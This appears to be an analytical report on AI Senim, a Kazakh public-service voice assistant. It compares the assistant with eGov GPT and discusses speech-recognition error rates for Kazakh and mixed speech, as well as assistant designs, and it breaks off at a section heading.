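# AI Senim: Kazakhstan's voice assistant for public services

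## What AI Senim is and who runs it

AI Senim is a voice assistant that answers spoken questions about how to obtain documents and benefits from the Kazakh state. *Senim* is Kazakh for "trust". The state corporation Government for Citizens, which runs the country's public service centres, presented the assistant in Astana in October 2026 at AI & Digital Bridge, an annual technology forum. AI Senim advises on more than 100 public services and receives 25,000 to 30,000 requests a month, about 40% of which it resolves itself.

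That traffic comes to between 800 and 1,000 requests a day, so people are using AI Senim in earnest. Searches in Russian, Kazakh and English found no launch date, developer, list of languages or future plans, and no information on whether people reach the assistant by telephone, in an app or at a terminal. The searches also did not find the text of the announcement, so any definitions the corporation gave for its three figures are missing. Some of this information may well be public.

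AI Senim's figures are hard to interpret without its launch date, channel and developer, so anyone who wants to judge the service would first have to ask the corporation for these details. Reaching 30,000 requests a month within weeks of opening would mean something different from staying at that level for two years. The channel matters because an app can show a list of required papers on a screen, while a caller on an ordinary telephone line has to remember it. Until someone names the developer, it is unclear who corrects wrong answers or who holds the recordings.

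The forum ran from 1 to 3 October, according to the digital ministry's news page, *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (GOV.KZ, 2026). The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development organised it with the technology park Astana Hub and the Astana city administration. Sponsors, including banks and telecom operators, covered the costs. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev toured the exhibition on the opening day. AI Senim is not among the exhibits that the ministry named afterwards. One of those exhibits, a digital service called Trusted Kazakhstan, has a similar name, but nothing found so far shows that they are the same service.

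The forum's award for government technology went to a different assistant, eGov GPT, which finds a service from a description of the user's situation and prepares the application. Astana TV's *AI & Digital Bridge 2026* (2026) reported that speakers at a panel on eGov 3.0, the rebuilt e-government portal, explained the aim of such tools: people who now search a catalogue for a service should in future have digital help at every stage of getting it.

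Digital Qazaqstan, the national strategy to 2029, aims to cut delivery times for public services and social support by at least half. Aliya Ospanova, who heads the Digital Government Support Centre, argued at the forum that digital transformation should be measured by its outcomes "rather than by the number of technologies introduced", according to GOV.KZ. AI Senim's figures do poorly by that standard, because the number of services measures coverage and the number of requests measures traffic. Only the 40% figure comes close to measuring an outcome, and none of the three shows whether anyone got a document sooner.

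### Government for Citizens and its service centres

A public service here means a document, registration, permit or payment that a person can claim from the state, such as a birth certificate, a car registration or a pension. Official rules for each service set out who may apply, which papers they need, how long the state may take and when it may refuse. If an assistant gets one of these details wrong, someone could waste a day travelling.

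Kazakhstan created Government for Citizens in 2016 by merging its public service centres with the state bodies that handled pension payments, real-estate registration and the land cadastre. It followed the model of Service Canada and Australia's Centrelink, which give people a single place to deal with many agencies.

A public service centre, which many people still call by its Russian abbreviation, TsON, is that front desk. Staff take the application, check the papers, pass the file to the agency that decides, and hand over the result. The corporation also deals with drivers and their cars. The news site El.kz reported that the corporation's chief executive, Arman Kenzhegaliyev, described plans at a government meeting for a digital platform to simplify vehicle registration, with biometric identification and checks of a car's history. According to the same report, he also described plans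 to use computer vision in driving tests.

The corporation runs AI Senim, but ministries and local authorities write most of the rules the assistant has to explain, and any of them can change a form or a deadline. Keeping its answers correct therefore depends on these bodies telling the corporation promptly about changes.

AI Senim's "more than 100 services" may cover about a quarter of the services the state offers citizens. Azamat Baimen, a managing director at the state IT company NITEC, told Euronews (2026) that citizens face more than 400 services spread over 20 systems, and businesses 600 over more than 10. The estimate of a quarter assumes that all of AI Senim's services are for citizens and that the corporation counts services the way NITEC does, but neither is certain. If the list includes services for businesses, the assistant covers a smaller share of those for citizens. The counts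 may also not be comparable, because one agency can easily list as three services what another lists as one.

The count is also a poor measure of demand, because people use some services far more than others. The 50 services in eGov GPT are among the most sought-after and make up about 30% of all citizens' applications, according to PrimeMinister.kz's *All State Bodies of Kazakhstan Transferred to Unified QazTech Development Platform*, but they are only roughly an eighth of the services on Baimen's count. AI Senim's hundred services would cover most of what people ask about if they were popular ones, but very little if they were obscure. No list of the services AI Senim covers turned up.

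### The 1414 contact centre and the earlier voice bot

People who prefer not to queue can call 1414, the short number of the Unified Contact Centre. Operators explain how to get a public service and which documents it requires. They also help callers who have trouble with the e-government portal or the electronic signature required for online applications.

Other public bodies run their own contact centres. El.kz reported that Kenzhegaliyev told the same government meeting about a planned pilot to unite more than 30 of these centres on the basis of 1414. Callers would no longer have to work out which agency handles a matter before dialling, but the operator or program answering would have to deal with a much wider range of questions. The searches did not establish whether the pilot went ahead.

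The contact centre already had a voice bot by then. Kenzhegaliyev said it advised on 60 public services and provided 10 types of service, including birth certificates, certificates of no criminal record and certificates from psychiatric and addiction clinics.

The gap between 60 and 10 matters because providing a service is much harder to automate than giving advice about it. To issue a birth certificate, for example, the bot must establish who is calling and reach the registers that hold the data. It needs neither step to explain which papers the certificate requires. All the examples are certificates, probably because the state can largely produce them from records it already has, with little to decide about the applicant. The published figure for AI Senim, more than 100 services, refers to advice. Whether the assistant also provides any services itself is unknown.

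El.kz's report on the bot has no clear date, but it quotes Olzhas Bektenov setting the government a task for the end of the year. This suggests that the meeting took place after he became prime minister in February 2024. The bot is therefore fairly recent, and its figures may have been out of date for some time before AI Senim appeared.

AI Senim may be the same bot under a new name, with its catalogue grown from 60 services to over 100. Both come from the same corporation and both talk, but no source found says they are the same. AI Senim could instead have grown out of another project Kenzhegaliyev announced at the same meeting, a consultant "with AI elements" for the self-service zones of public service centres, where visitors handle their business without a clerk. It may also have come from neither project.

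Another assistant, alem.gpt, is separate from AI Senim. On 23 October 2026, three weeks after the forum, officials in Astana showed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a Self-Service Center where people access government and business services by talking or writing to a program in ordinary language. GOV.KZ reports that this program is alem.gpt and that it runs on AI models in a domestic computing cluster. These details should not be assumed to apply to AI Senim.

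### The basic terms

We also found no information about AI Senim's internal design. But voice assistants of this type have much in common, so one imagined call is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

Many people in Kazakhstan use *mixed speech*, which means two languages within one sentence or conversation. For example, a father asking for a new copy of his daughter's birth certificate might begin his sentence in Kazakh and end it in Russian. Software designed to handle one language at a time can fail to process such a request.

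*Speech recognition* turns the recording of his voice into text. A *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and write language, interprets his request and drafts a reply. A model that relies only on its training may give him last year's fee or deadline as if it were current. The usual remedy is *retrieval*, in which the system fetches the official text on the service before answering and the model bases its reply on that text.

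The official text may not cover the father's case, for example if the family registered the birth abroad or the old certificate has a misspelt surname. The assistant should then transfer him to a human operator or consultant, which is called a *handover*. A good handover passes on what he has already explained, so that he does not have to start again.

The *resolution rate* is the share of requests counted as settled by the assistant without a person. The corporation gave AI Senim's rate as 40%. This figure depends heavily on the counting rule, because a caller who hangs up satisfied can look the same in a call log as one who hangs up in disgust. If a caller rings again the next day about the same certificate, that is a *repeat contact*, and it is often the only sign in the data that the first answer failed.

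## Advising on a service or completing the application

Designers have to decide early whether an assistant will only advise people on a service or also apply for it on their behalf. A father who asks how to replace a birth certificate, for example, may want a list of papers, or he may want the assistant to order the certificate. AI Senim gives advice. eGov GPT prepares applications, and the government wants it to become the general way people deal with the state.

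### What each job requires

An assistant that advises on services needs correct, current texts, because it has to pick the right service out of hundreds and then give the required documents, fee, deadline and place to apply. Kazakhstan's eGov Mobile app has had a written assistant, eGov AI, since August 2025. It explains services in plain language in a chat, according to eGov.kz's *New version of the eGov Mobile application is now available* (2025). Uzbekistan's assistant, Muxlisa AI, also speaks. The sample questions in UZINFOCOM's *Muxlisa AI is now on the my.gov.uz portal* (2025) include how to apply for an ID card.

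Even advice is hard to get right. Slides published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, show that the accuracy of eGov AI's answers rose from 48.2% to 75.3% over successive rounds of testing.

In addition to good texts, an assistant that files applications needs proof of identity, access to state databases, the user's consent and a way to undo mistakes.

Users must first verify their identity, which prevents others from applying in their name. Kazakhstan's e-government has had biometric identification since 2020, according to Marabai's *This country's AI-driven government overhaul is starting to pay off*. Users can also use an electronic signature.

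Completing an application is a bigger job than advising on one because it depends on state databases. Slides at the Kazakhstan Institute for Strategic Studies (KISI, 2026) show more than 300 of them behind the country's digital services. Data passes between state systems through the e-government gateway, which carried more than 19 billion transactions in a year, according to PrimeMinister.kz. If a register goes down, the assistant can still give advice, but it has to stop partway through an application.

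El.kz's *How 50 AI agents to transform the lives of Kazakhstanis by 2027* (2026) reports an example that vice-minister Dmitry Mun gave in April 2026. A parent asks aloud to move a child to another school, and the program picks out the options, fetches the data and asks the parent to confirm by biometrics. Confirmation should establish both that the right person is there and that they understand what is about to be sent. A face scan establishes only their identity, so the assistant should display the finished application or read it back before asking for the scan.

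Official accounts of eGov GPT describe how a request is processed, but none found explains how a user can withdraw an application or correct one already sent. At a minimum, the user should get a copy of the application and be able to cancel it until the agency starts work. After that, probably only the agency can correct a mistake.

Pokidaev (2026), in *AI E-Government in Kazakhstan Expands Into Jobs and Benefits*, distinguishes a chatbot that suggests the wrong service from an algorithm that misjudges someone's right to a benefit. A wrongly filed application falls between the two, because it puts an error into the state's records under a person's name but does not itself decide anything.

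### eGov GPT and AlemGPT

In January 2026 Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister in charge of AI and digital development, told a government meeting that his ministry was testing a platform called AlemGPT. According to Tengrinews' *All public services to be moved to AlemGPT in Kazakhstan*, the platform would take people from first request to final result in one place. El.kz's *AI for public services* (2026) explained that users would describe their situation in writing, and AlemGPT would then help them fill in the data and check that they were doing it correctly. The ministry called the platform "multi-agent", which usually means several specialised programs share the work.

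By August, officials were describing an assistant called eGov GPT, which had launched in April and did much the same. Leila Tastanova (2026), in *Незримый ассистент* ("The Invisible Assistant"), gives Madiyev's examples: someone writes "I need to register my address" or "my child starts school this year", and eGov GPT handles the request through to a result.

eGov GPT is probably either AlemGPT under a new name or a service built on that platform. Pokidaev writes that the government was testing eGov GPT earlier in the year, and the tests that officials announced in January were of AlemGPT. But no source found states that the ministry renamed anything, and the old name has survived. Marabai wrote in May that Kazakhstan had launched AlemGPT. In late October GOV.KZ still used "alem.gpt" for the assistant in the Self-Service Center, although other official accounts put eGov GPT on the terminals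 in such places.

The names eGov AI and AlemLLM are also easy to confuse with these. eGov AI is the older adviser, and eGov.kz's *Digitalization of Kazakhstan* lists it separately from AlemGPT. *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian* (Elliott Ahn, 2026) describes AlemLLM as one of several language models that eGov GPT can use.

### How much eGov GPT covers

Nagima Abuova (2026) reported in *eGov GPT Expansion Advances Kazakhstan's Digital Government Push* that in August Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov instructed the ministry to raise the number of services in eGov GPT from 50 to 150 by the end of the year, and that Madiyev expected their share of citizens' requests to rise from about 30% to about 70%. Ayana Birbayeva (2026) wrote in *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT* of "another 150", which would make 200, but the official texts give 150 as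 the total.

Astana TV's *Жыл соңына дейін eGov GPT арқылы 150-ге жуық қызмет қолжетімді болады* (2026) gives the latest official count found, 51 services on 6 October. By then Madiyev was saying that the 150 services would cover 80% of all traffic. eGov GPT had gained one service in eight weeks and needed 99 more in the remaining twelve, or more than one a day. On 30 November, Ahn still put the number at about 50. The target is still possible, since teams can prepare many services in parallel and release them together, but nothing published so far suggests that the ministry is close.

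The percentages are also hard to reconcile. If 50 services make up 30% of requests, each accounts for 0.6% on average. For 150 services to reach 80%, the next hundred would have to average about 0.5% each, almost as much as the first 50. Yet Birbayeva quotes Rostislav Konyashkin, the first vice-minister, as saying that the top ten services account for 79–80% of citizens' traffic. If he is right and everyone is counting the same thing, the 50 services in eGov GPT cannot be the 50 most popular. More likely the officials are counting different things, such as applications in one case and visits or downloaded certificates in the other. Comparing AI Senim's coverage with eGov GPT's would therefore require the number of requests per service rather than these percentages.

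### eGov 3.0 and QazTech

eGov GPT can only file an application if the service underneath can accept one from a program. Much of the work is therefore on the systems behind the assistant.

Abuova reports that Madiyev said the old government portal had reached its technical limits. Konyashkin told the forum panel covered by Astana TV that the replacement, eGov 3.0, runs on QazTech, a shared platform that gives state bodies infrastructure, security, development tools and ready-made components. State bodies have been moving to QazTech since 1 April 2026, and a moratorium bars them from creating new systems elsewhere.

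The ministry planned to move 39 systems in 2026. PrimeMinister.kz reported that ten were fully working on the platform in August, and Madiyev said in October that the year's plan was 92% complete. His main example is first-grade enrolment, which developers rebuilt on QazTech. The rebuilt service had processed more than 365,000 applications and was in its second month without a failure.

Tastanova reports that every public service is due to be rebuilt for the new portal, without unnecessary steps or requirements. That may partly explain why AI Senim covers twice as many services as eGov GPT. A ministry may have to rebuild a service before it can be added to eGov GPT, while an adviser such as AI Senim needs someone to write and check a text. Rebuilding a service can also change its steps, so the changes that help eGov GPT will keep making AI Senim's texts outdated.

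### A lost identity card

Suppose a woman in Shymkent has lost her identity card. The table outlines the general steps for replacing it and shows who would do each one with each type of assistant. The official rules may require other steps, such as taking a new photograph.

| Step | With a voice adviser | With an assistant that files applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Describe the loss | The woman | The woman |
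| 2. Identify the service (replacement after loss) | The assistant | The assistant |
| 3. Explain the papers, fee and deadline | The assistant | The assistant |
| 4. Prove identity | The woman, at a service centre or on the portal | The woman, by face scan or electronic signature |
| 5. Fetch the data the state already holds | A clerk or the portal | The assistant, through the gateway |
| 6. Fill in the application | A clerk, or the woman online | The assistant |
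| 7. Check it and consent | The woman | The woman |
| 8. Send it | A clerk, or the woman online | The assistant |
| 9. Decide and make the card | The issuing agency | The issuing agency |
| 10. Collect the card | The woman | The woman |
| 11. Correct a mistake | The woman, with a clerk's help | The assistant until the agency starts work, then a clerk |

The adviser does two of the eleven steps, while the other assistant does five and part of a sixth. Neither decides anything about the card, and she still has to collect it, though Pokidaev reports plans for terminals that take identity card applications and parcel lockers where people can collect finished documents, even at weekends. It is unclear whether eGov GPT already handles lost cards.

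Step 4 is awkward here because she has lost her usual proof of identity. If she still has her phone, she can use a face scan instead. If the phone was stolen with the card, she cannot open the app, but she could borrow a phone and ask an adviser what to do next.

Now suppose her son lost his card and she calls on his behalf, but the assistant treats the request as being about her card. An assistant that only advises would explain the wrong rules, and she would probably notice when it described the requirements for adults. An assistant that files applications might report her own card as lost. If that report cancels her card, she no longer has a valid one, and it may not be possible to restore it even if she finds the mistake an hour later. So step 7 should specify the person, the document and what will happen to the old card.

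### The instruction on separate agents

Central government bodies have been instructed to stop building their own AI agents for citizens unless the agents connect to eGov GPT, according to Ahn's opinion article in The Astana Times. The article does not say who gave the instruction or when, and no other source was found for it. The instructions from the 11 August government meeting that appear in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Year of Digitalization and AI, Implementation of the Digital Qazaqstan Strategy* do not include it.

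The instruction may be less of a change from the ministry's earlier plan than it seems. According to Astana Hub, the ministry had planned to develop 50 AI agents with all government agencies by the end of 2026. By April, officials were already describing those agents as a group headed by AlemGPT, and an agent that connects to eGov GPT still fits that plan.

Read literally, the instruction does not cover Government for Citizens, which is a state corporation and not a central government body. Other orders suggest that the wording matters, because they explicitly include such organizations. The government's October 2025 ban on separate mobile apps covered "government bodies and their subordinate organizations", according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Digital Headquarters*. The order to adopt the national messenger Aitu named "quasi-public organizations" as well as agencies, according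 to Silk Way TV's *Kazakhstan to introduce AITU messenger in all government agencies*.

This is still thin evidence, because Ahn reports the instruction in one sentence and the original may be broader. It is also unclear whether "AI agent" includes a program that only gives advice, or whether "stop building" applies to one already in use. The corporation should get the original text and ask the ministry what it covers. Even if the instruction applies, AI Senim could comply by connecting to eGov GPT.

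### One assistant or two

The best argument for a single assistant is that people should not have to know which program does what. If someone who has lost a card asks one assistant for advice and is sent to another to apply for a replacement, they have to explain everything again. Two assistants can also contradict each other about the same fee. With one, the state has only one set of texts to keep current and one place to correct wrong answers. Madiyev has this in mind when he calls for "a universal AI assistant".

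Voice alone does not justify a second assistant either, since Ahn writes that people can already speak to eGov GPT in Kazakh or Russian. Ukraine likewise added speech to Diia.AI, the existing assistant on its government portal, in July 2026. It answers aloud and shows the same text on the screen, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Just say your request* (2026). GovInsider's *Ukrainian residents can now speak to its government portal Diia.AI* reports that people can use it to check which services they qualify for and request documents such as income certificates.

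The first argument for a separate adviser is that it can help people whom an app serves badly. UZINFOCOM notes that speech helps those who cannot read or type. An adviser that requires no identification can take questions from someone without a smartphone or electronic signature, or from a neighbour calling for them. It holds less personal data and cannot file anything by mistake. It can cover services that nobody has rebuilt yet and keep working when the portal is down.

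In the same month as the Diia.AI update, Ukraine's economy ministry announced a separate voice assistant for the State Employment Service's telephone line. During the pilot, it handled nearly 2,700 calls and gave almost complete coverage outside business hours, according to the Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine's *Ministry of Economy Launches Ukraine's First AI Voice Assistant* (2026). It also answers during air raid alerts, when operators cannot. Answering calls at night is a real gain, but these figures don't measure whether callers got correct answers.

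If there were a single assistant, AI Senim would either become a voice interface to eGov GPT or close. As a voice interface, it would need a safe way to identify callers, and the corporation would have to make sure that people who cannot pass the identity check still get advice. The services that AI Senim covers but eGov GPT does not would also have to stay available somewhere until the ministries rebuild them.

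AI Senim could remain a separate adviser, but it should draw on the same official texts as eGov GPT. When a caller is ready to apply, the assistant could send a link that opens the right service in eGov GPT, or pass the call to an operator. This looks like the better option for now. The strongest arguments for a single assistant are that it would avoid conflicting answers and repeated explanations, but shared texts and a working link would mostly solve those problems. AI Senim would also remain available to people who cannot use the app. The case for separation would be weaker if AI Senim turned out to work only inside an app, because its users would then already have access to eGov GPT.

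## How a spoken question becomes an answer

When the father from the imagined call asks for his daughter's birth certificate, several programs process his sentence in turn, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the answer. The sources found for this report do not state which design AI Senim uses. In the closest published account, *IVR на базе искусственного интеллекта для задач колл-центров* ("AI-based IVR for call-centre tasks"), Komerbay and Apbaz (2024) describe how they connected speech recognition, a language model with retrieval and a synthetic voice to the telephone system of a different Kazakh call centre. IVR, or interactive voice response, is the technology behind recorded telephone menus. Their system sorts calls into about 200 categories and does not explain public services, but an assistant like AI Senim has to do similar work before it can explain them.

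### One request, step by step

Suppose the father says "Маған қызымның туу туралы куәлігі керек", which means "I need my daughter's birth certificate". The software first has to detect where his speech starts and ends. Ending the recording at the first short pause cuts him off while he looks for a word, but waiting for a long silence delays every answer.

The next step is speech recognition. Much of the recent work on recognizing Kazakh speech uses Whisper, a model from OpenAI. Whisper charts how loud each pitch in the recording is from moment to moment, then predicts the text from that chart piece by piece. Some systems produce several candidate transcripts and use a second program to pick the most plausible one.

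Next, the assistant has to find the right service. Komerbay and Apbaz point out that nobody could choose among 200 categories by pressing buttons, and that callers don't have to know the official name for their problem. In Tastanova's report on eGov GPT, for example, a person registering an address uses the Soviet-era word for it, "прописка". The father's wording is close to the official name, but it fits both a first certificate and a replacement, so the assistant has to ask which he needs.

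The assistant can then fetch the official text, most safely by looking up the service's number in the catalogue. A search for similar wording could return the rules for first certificates, which use mostly the same words as the rules for replacements.

The language model writes a reply from that text. For a caller with no screen, the reply should start with what matters most and offer to repeat the rest. The program should copy the fee and the deadline directly from the official text, because the model can change them by rewording them.

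Finally, speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Open-source Kazakh voices are still weak at this. Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues (2026), in *TRILOGUE*, asked two Kazakh speakers to rate how easy it was to understand recordings of dialogues. They rated nearly all the human recordings as good, but only 4% of the synthetic ones, and they found two thirds of the synthetic ones less than acceptable. Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Speech*, got a better result with another open-source voice. A native speaker on the team found 94% of 120 samples mostly intelligible, but 38% differed seriously from the text they were supposed to read. In one example from the project, the voice turned the city of Oskemen into "Askemin". An error like this could send a caller to the wrong address, even if every word of the answer was easy to understand.

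Russian words make synthesis harder. Mussakhojayeva, Khassanov and Varol (2022) explain in *KazakhTTS2* that most Kazakh words are stressed on the last syllable and spelled much as they sound. Neither is true of the many Russian words that Kazakh speakers use.

### Word error rate

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its *word error rate* (WER), which compares the transcript with what the person said:

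WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. The father's sentence has six words. If the transcript reads "Маған қызының туу туралы куәлік керек", it contains two substitutions: қызымның ("my daughter's") has become қызының ("his or her daughter's"), and куәлігі ("certificate") has lost its ending. The WER is (2 + 0 + 0) / 6, or 33%. WER can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words.

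The assistant would probably still find the right service from that transcript. If the recogniser instead drops only туу ("birth"), the WER is just 1/6, or 17%, but the word that identifies the service is gone. The remaining words could point to an identity card (жеке куәлік). So the transcript with half the error rate is more likely to lead to a wrong answer. Anyone choosing a recogniser should also check how often it catches the words that distinguish services, and then test whole answers.

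*Character error rate* is the same formula applied to letters. In the first transcript, three of the sentence's 34 letters are wrong or missing, so the rate is about 9%.

### Why Kazakh calls are hard to transcribe

Kazakh adds suffixes where English adds separate words. Кітаптарымда, for example, means "in my books". *KazMorphLM* (Karabaliyev and Kolesnikova, 2026) reports that a single noun can have more than 100 forms. Many of these appear rarely or never in a recogniser's training data. One wrong letter in a suffix also makes the whole word count as wrong.

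In *Multilingual Automatic Speech Recognition Interface for Typing*, Makhataeva, Atymtay and colleagues asked 38 people to read texts aloud. The study took place at Nazarbayev University's Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI), which has produced much of the Kazakh speech data. The word error rate (WER) was 26.3% in Kazakh, more than twice the 11.9% in Russian. The character error rates were much closer, at 5.3% and 3.8%, so part of the gap between the languages comes from counting whole words.

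*KazMorphLM* tries to handle suffixes directly by splitting words into stems and suffixes. The program then gives each candidate transcript four scores: how well it fits the sound, how plausible its sequence of words is, how plausible its suffixes are, and how well it follows vowel harmony. Vowel harmony is the rule that all the vowels in a Kazakh word should come from the same group, either "back" or "front". On FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud, the system reached a WER of 6.86%, which is 14.6% lower in relative terms than with a model that scored only whole words.

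Unless the program makes exceptions, the harmony score could mark down words that callers to public services need. The published formula sorts a word's vowels into front and back and takes the larger group's share, so a word with only one kind scores 1. Куәлік ("certificate") scores only two thirds, because у counts as a back vowel while ә and і count as front ones. The borrowed word документі ("his document") also scores below 1.

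Telephone sound makes recognition harder in any language. Traditional lines cut off everything above about 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the difference between consonants such as с and ф, and calls from the street add noise. *Shala Kazakh*, Talap's 2025 thesis at Nazarbayev University, describes a 2020 study by Ubskii, Matveev and Minker that used call-centre recordings. Their bilingual system had a WER of 49.4% on Kazakh calls, some of which included Russian phrases, and 37.4% on Russian calls. A system trained only on Russian had a WER of 31.9% on the Russian calls, so covering Kazakh as well made Russian recognition less accurate. Recognition has improved a great deal since then, but none of the newer results below come from telephone calls.

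Mixed speech is even harder to recognise when a single word combines both languages. *A Crowdsourced Open-Source Kazakh Speech Corpus and Initial Speech Recognition Baseline* (Khassanov, Mussakhojayeva and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Men magazinge bardym" ("I went to a store"), in which the Russian *magazin* takes a Kazakh ending. The paper's recogniser did badly on such speech. The models in *A Study of Multilingual End-to-End Speech Recognition for Kazakh, Russian, and English* (2021) could transcribe speech that switched language between sentences, but not within them. The father could easily say свидетельствосы, the Russian word for "certificate" with a Kazakh suffix.

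Some systems first detect the language, then send the recording to a Kazakh or a Russian recogniser. This works badly if the detector mistakes a borrowed word for a change of language. Savelyev (2026), in *Loanword or Switch?*, studied the problem in written messages. "Качествосы жақсы, арзан" ("The quality is good, and it's cheap") is a Kazakh sentence with one borrowed word, while "Курьер молодец, уақытында әкелді" ("Well done to the courier, he delivered it on time") changes language halfway. A rule that looked for letters from both alphabets flagged 27,628 Telegram messages as mixed, but only 460 of them were.

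Savelyev's best model found 95% of the mixed messages in a test set, and 95% of the messages it classified as mixed really were. One person did all the labelling, so others might label some messages differently. The model also had the whole message, whereas a live assistant would have to choose a recogniser while the caller is still speaking. A single recogniser for both languages avoids that choice.

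### Recognition results from 2025 and 2026

*Using Songs to Improve Kazakh Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yeshpanov, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown by type of speech. It uses Kazakh Speech Corpus 2 (KSC2), ISSAI's collection of more than 1,100 hours of transcribed recordings. In the table, "tuned" means that researchers trained the model further on recordings in the relevant language.

| Test speech | Recogniser | Kazakh WER | Russian WER | Source |
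| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Television news (KSC2) | Whisper, tuned on KSC2 | 5% | – | Yeshpanov |
| Sentences read aloud (FLEURS) | KazMorphLM with two recognition models | 7% | – | Karabaliyev and Kolesnikova |
| Talk shows (KSC2) | Whisper, tuned on KSC2 | 14% | – | Yeshpanov |
| Podcasts (KSC2) | Whisper, tuned on KSC2 | 19% | – | Yeshpanov |
| Texts read aloud by 38 people | Whisper, tuned by ISSAI | 26% | 12% | Makhataeva and colleagues |
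| News read by synthetic voices | Tuned wav2vec2 for Kazakh, untuned Whisper for Russian | 34% | 9% | Aristombayeva and colleagues |
| Mixed speech from TikTok | Whisper, tuned on Kazakh, Russian and mixed speech | 36% (mixed) | – | Talap |
| Scripted dialogues read aloud | Untuned Whisper | 68% | 14% | Chun and colleagues |

Tuning accounts for much of the range. Without it, Whisper works well in Russian but fails in Kazakh. Error rates also depend heavily on the test. Yeshpanov ran the same untuned version of Whisper on three Kazakh collections and measured a WER of 21% on FLEURS, 48% on a set made up mostly of proverbs, and 81% on KSC2. A single Kazakh error rate from a supplier is therefore close to useless unless the supplier names the test.

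The developers of ISSAI's own model report a word error rate of 8.84% in Kazakh, down from 21.55% before tuning, but the rate was three times as high when 38 volunteers read to it in a study. The volunteers were students and staff of one university, with an average age of 27, and they read prepared texts. Older callers describing a problem in their own words would probably be harder to transcribe. Before the volunteers corrected the transcripts, the word error rate was significantly higher in Kazakh than in the other two languages, which contradicts the statement in the study's abstract that error rates did not differ significantly between the languages.

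The KSC2 figures are probably the best guide to how much spontaneous speech adds to the error rate. The same model made almost four times as many errors on podcasts as on television news. It had trained on other recordings from the same corpus, so it should do worse on unfamiliar material. Mixed speech may explain some of the difference, because Talap puts its share at about 10% in the corpus's podcasts and television shows. But people in podcasts also interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, and the figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

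Talap tested mixed speech more directly, with 52 hours of jokes, casual talk and live streams from TikTok. A model trained only on Kazakh before it was trained on these clips had a WER of 48.8%. When Talap added 110 hours of Russian to the earlier training, the WER fell to 36.0%. This suggests that developers with few mixed recordings should at least use plenty of both languages. Talap split the collection by audio file, so the same TikTok creators may appear in both the training and test clips. If so, the WER would be higher for new speakers.

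Even a separate error rate for mixed speech can hide errors in one of the languages. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested 11 systems on speech that mixes English with Yoruba, a Nigerian language. A system's overall WER correlated strongly with its errors on English words (0.74) but hardly at all with its errors on Yoruba words (−0.10). Nobody appears to have run the same test on Kazakh and Russian. If the pattern holds there, a recogniser could have a low overall WER and still miss the Russian word that names the document. Testers should count errors separately for each language and at the points where speakers switch.

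Kazakh developers offer systems for this kind of speech. Cybernet AI says its model "understands live, mixed conversational speech", according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Develops Central Asia's Largest AI Model for Turkic Speech Recognition*. A buyer should choose recordings of real calls to the service and ask for the error rate on them.

### Three possible designs

The oldest design uses fixed *intents*, which are types of request that the developers have defined in advance, such as "replace a birth certificate". Each intent has a scripted answer, which suits simple, frequent questions. The voice assistant at Moscow's city contact centre gives callers addresses, tells them whether a document is ready and takes meter readings, according to ICT.Moscow's *Voice Assistant of the Citywide Contact Center*. Those tasks would fit fixed intents well, though the description does not cover how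 the assistant works.

A language model with retrieval follows the steps described above, and developers in Kazakhstan have already built parts for such a system. Nazarbayev University's *ISSAI Unveils Kazakhstan's Next Generation of AI Technologies* describes MangiSoz 2.0, which recognises, synthesises and translates speech, and Oylan 2.5, an assistant that can answer from documents in Kazakh, Russian and English. In June 2026, ISSAI and the health software company Damumed showed a prototype that uses both product lines to turn doctors' consultations into medical records (ISSAI, 2026). Writing up a consultation is a different task from answering a caller, but both require linking speech recognition to a language model.

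The third design is a single model that takes in speech and produces speech without a separate transcript. It can respond quickly and could detect hesitation or distress in a caller's voice. There is little evidence on how well it works in less common languages. In the Yoruba tests, a dedicated speech recogniser had a lower overall word error rate than any of the five models that combine speech and language processing. Those five were fairly small, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

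No source found measures cost and delay for all three, so the table compares them by how they work.

| Design | Cost | Delay | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed intents with scripted answers | Low per call, but staff must write and update every script in both languages | Shortest, because the answer is ready to play | No script fits, or the nearest one answers a different question |
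| Language model with retrieval | More computing per call, but staff maintain official texts instead of scripts | Usually longest, because recognition, search, writing and synthesis each take time | A fluent answer with a wrong detail, or one based on the wrong text |
| Speech in, speech out | Usually the most computing per minute, plus extra work to tie answers to official texts | Short, because there are fewer steps | A misheard request, with no reliable transcript to show what went wrong |

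For advice on public services, the second design with some scripted parts looks best. Staff can use its transcript and retrieved text to find out which step failed, which matters more here than a second or two of delay. Fixed wording is still better for fees, deadlines and warnings, because having a model rephrase the rule adds nothing. A small service with ten common questions could do without the language model.

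### How errors multiply

Each step can only work with what the step before it passes on. Take some invented rates. The assistant understands 95% of requests, matches 92% of those to the right service, and answers 95% of those correctly. The share of callers who get a correct answer is

0.95 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.83

or 83%, although no single step is below 92%. Out of 1,000 requests, the assistant misunderstands 50, sends 76 to the wrong service and gives 44 wrong answers about the right service. The matching step is the best one to work on first. Halving its errors would raise the total to almost 87%.

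A request can be understood even when some of its words are transcribed incorrectly. The father's request was still understood at a word error rate (WER) of 33%, so a WER of 5% does not mean that 95% of requests are understood.

The rates also differ between callers, which an average over all calls would not show. If the assistant understood 97% of requests in Russian but only 85% in Kazakh, and everything else stayed the same, 85% of Russian speakers and 74% of Kazakh speakers would get a correct answer.

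In practice, the total can be better or worse than the multiplied figure. A language model can often repair a misheard suffix from the rest of the sentence, and a caller can correct the assistant if it first repeats what it understood. The total can be worse because developers often measure each step on clean input. The matching rate, for example, may have been measured on typed questions, in which case it will fall on faulty transcripts.

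### When to answer, ask or hand over

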